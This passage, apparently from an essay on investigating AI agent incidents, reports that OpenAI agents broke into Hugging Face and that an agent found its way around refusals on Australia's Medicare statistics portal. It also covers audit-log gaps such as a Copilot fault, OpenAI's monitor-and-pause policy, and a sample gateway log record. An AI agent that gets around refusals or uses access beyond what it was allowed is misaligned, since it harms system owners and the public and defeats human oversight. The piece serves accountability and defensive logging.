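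Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail. Each company had only part of the evidence, which was not enough to identify the attack.

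OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags an agent's reasoning or actions. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the warning is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and gives no rate of false alarms. If false alarms are too common, staff may again put off responding to a real warning.

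### 84 days to report the Medicare access

OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach uncovered an earlier incident. On 18 June an agent was using a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to research medical spending. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI told the magazine the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the authorities say the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

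| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accessed the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI became aware of it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia, a government agency, reported it to the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 24 September | The government announced it | 98 |

OpenAI's staff discovered the access weeks later, so the company must have kept some record of it. The most likely reason for the delay is that nobody searched the records for this kind of behaviour until August.

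It is less clear what records Australia had. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent received refusals, but a portal can refuse a request without logging it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

Records do not explain the second delay, the 10 to 40 days between OpenAI learning of the access and telling the government. OpenAI's press statements describe the review and its findings but give no reason for the wait. Services Australia reported the matter five days after OpenAI told the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well. A taskforce is reviewing whether the government's procedures suit incidents involving AI.

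### A file that Copilot read without logging it

Investigators had records of both incidents, but such records can be missing. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio described a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents. In some circumstances, Copilot could summarise a file without creating the expected entry in the company's audit log.

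Korman had reported the fault to Microsoft in July, and Microsoft fixed it in August. According to Korman, Microsoft rated it "important" but issued no CVE number and did not plan to notify customers, since they did not have to install the fix themselves. That policy is reasonable when a patch fully repairs a flaw, but it is a poor one for a flaw in a log, because the patch cannot restore the missing entries. Without a notice, a company that had used the log to clear an employee of copying files would have had no reason to reopen the case.

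A hash chain would not have exposed the gap, just as the chain in Sahu's receipts cannot reveal an unrecorded action. To detect the gap, the company would have needed a separate record kept by the system that stored the file.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose the sorting agent leaks a private file in a public comment and its owner hears about it three months later. The gateway's record of the comment might look like this:

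```
run:      R-1187, assigned by the gateway
time:     10:12:04, from the gateway's clock
prompt:   HASH-OF-PROMPT, with the text stored separately
read:     issue 42; a file in a private repository
call:     post a comment on issue 42
reply:    201 (created), with GitHub's number for the comment
```

The gateway writes this record on a machine the agent cannot reach, as GitHub does with its logs at each boundary. It also assigns the run's identifier. Until early July, many workloads shared one credential for OpenAI's package server, so it could not show which agent had made a request. The agents chose their own names on the message board, and the investigators had to search the transcripts to find out which agent was which. A broker that issues a different token for each run avoids this problem.

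An investigator can use the prompt's hash to find the text that the model had read before the call, including the stranger's issue. If the model's requests also pass through a proxy, the owner can compare the tool call in the model's output with the call that reached the gateway. A mismatch would reveal the kind of substitution that misled readers of OpenAI's transcripts. This works only for calls that leave the agent's machine, because a command that runs entirely inside the container never reaches the gateway.

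GitHub's number for the comment links the gateway's log to a record that the owner does not control. To make the comparison Hartman recommends, the owner can randomly sample comments from GitHub each month and look for the matching gateway records, much as Wijk and colleagues did with the message board.

Both records have to be kept until someone asks for them. A portal that kept its logs for 60 days would have deleted the 18 June logs more than three weeks before Australia heard from OpenAI. The six months that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems would have left about three months to spare. The stored prompts need to be kept as long as the log.

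Finally, the owner has to name someone who reads the alerts and can stop the agent without first proving that it has done harm. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew which test was responsible, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.
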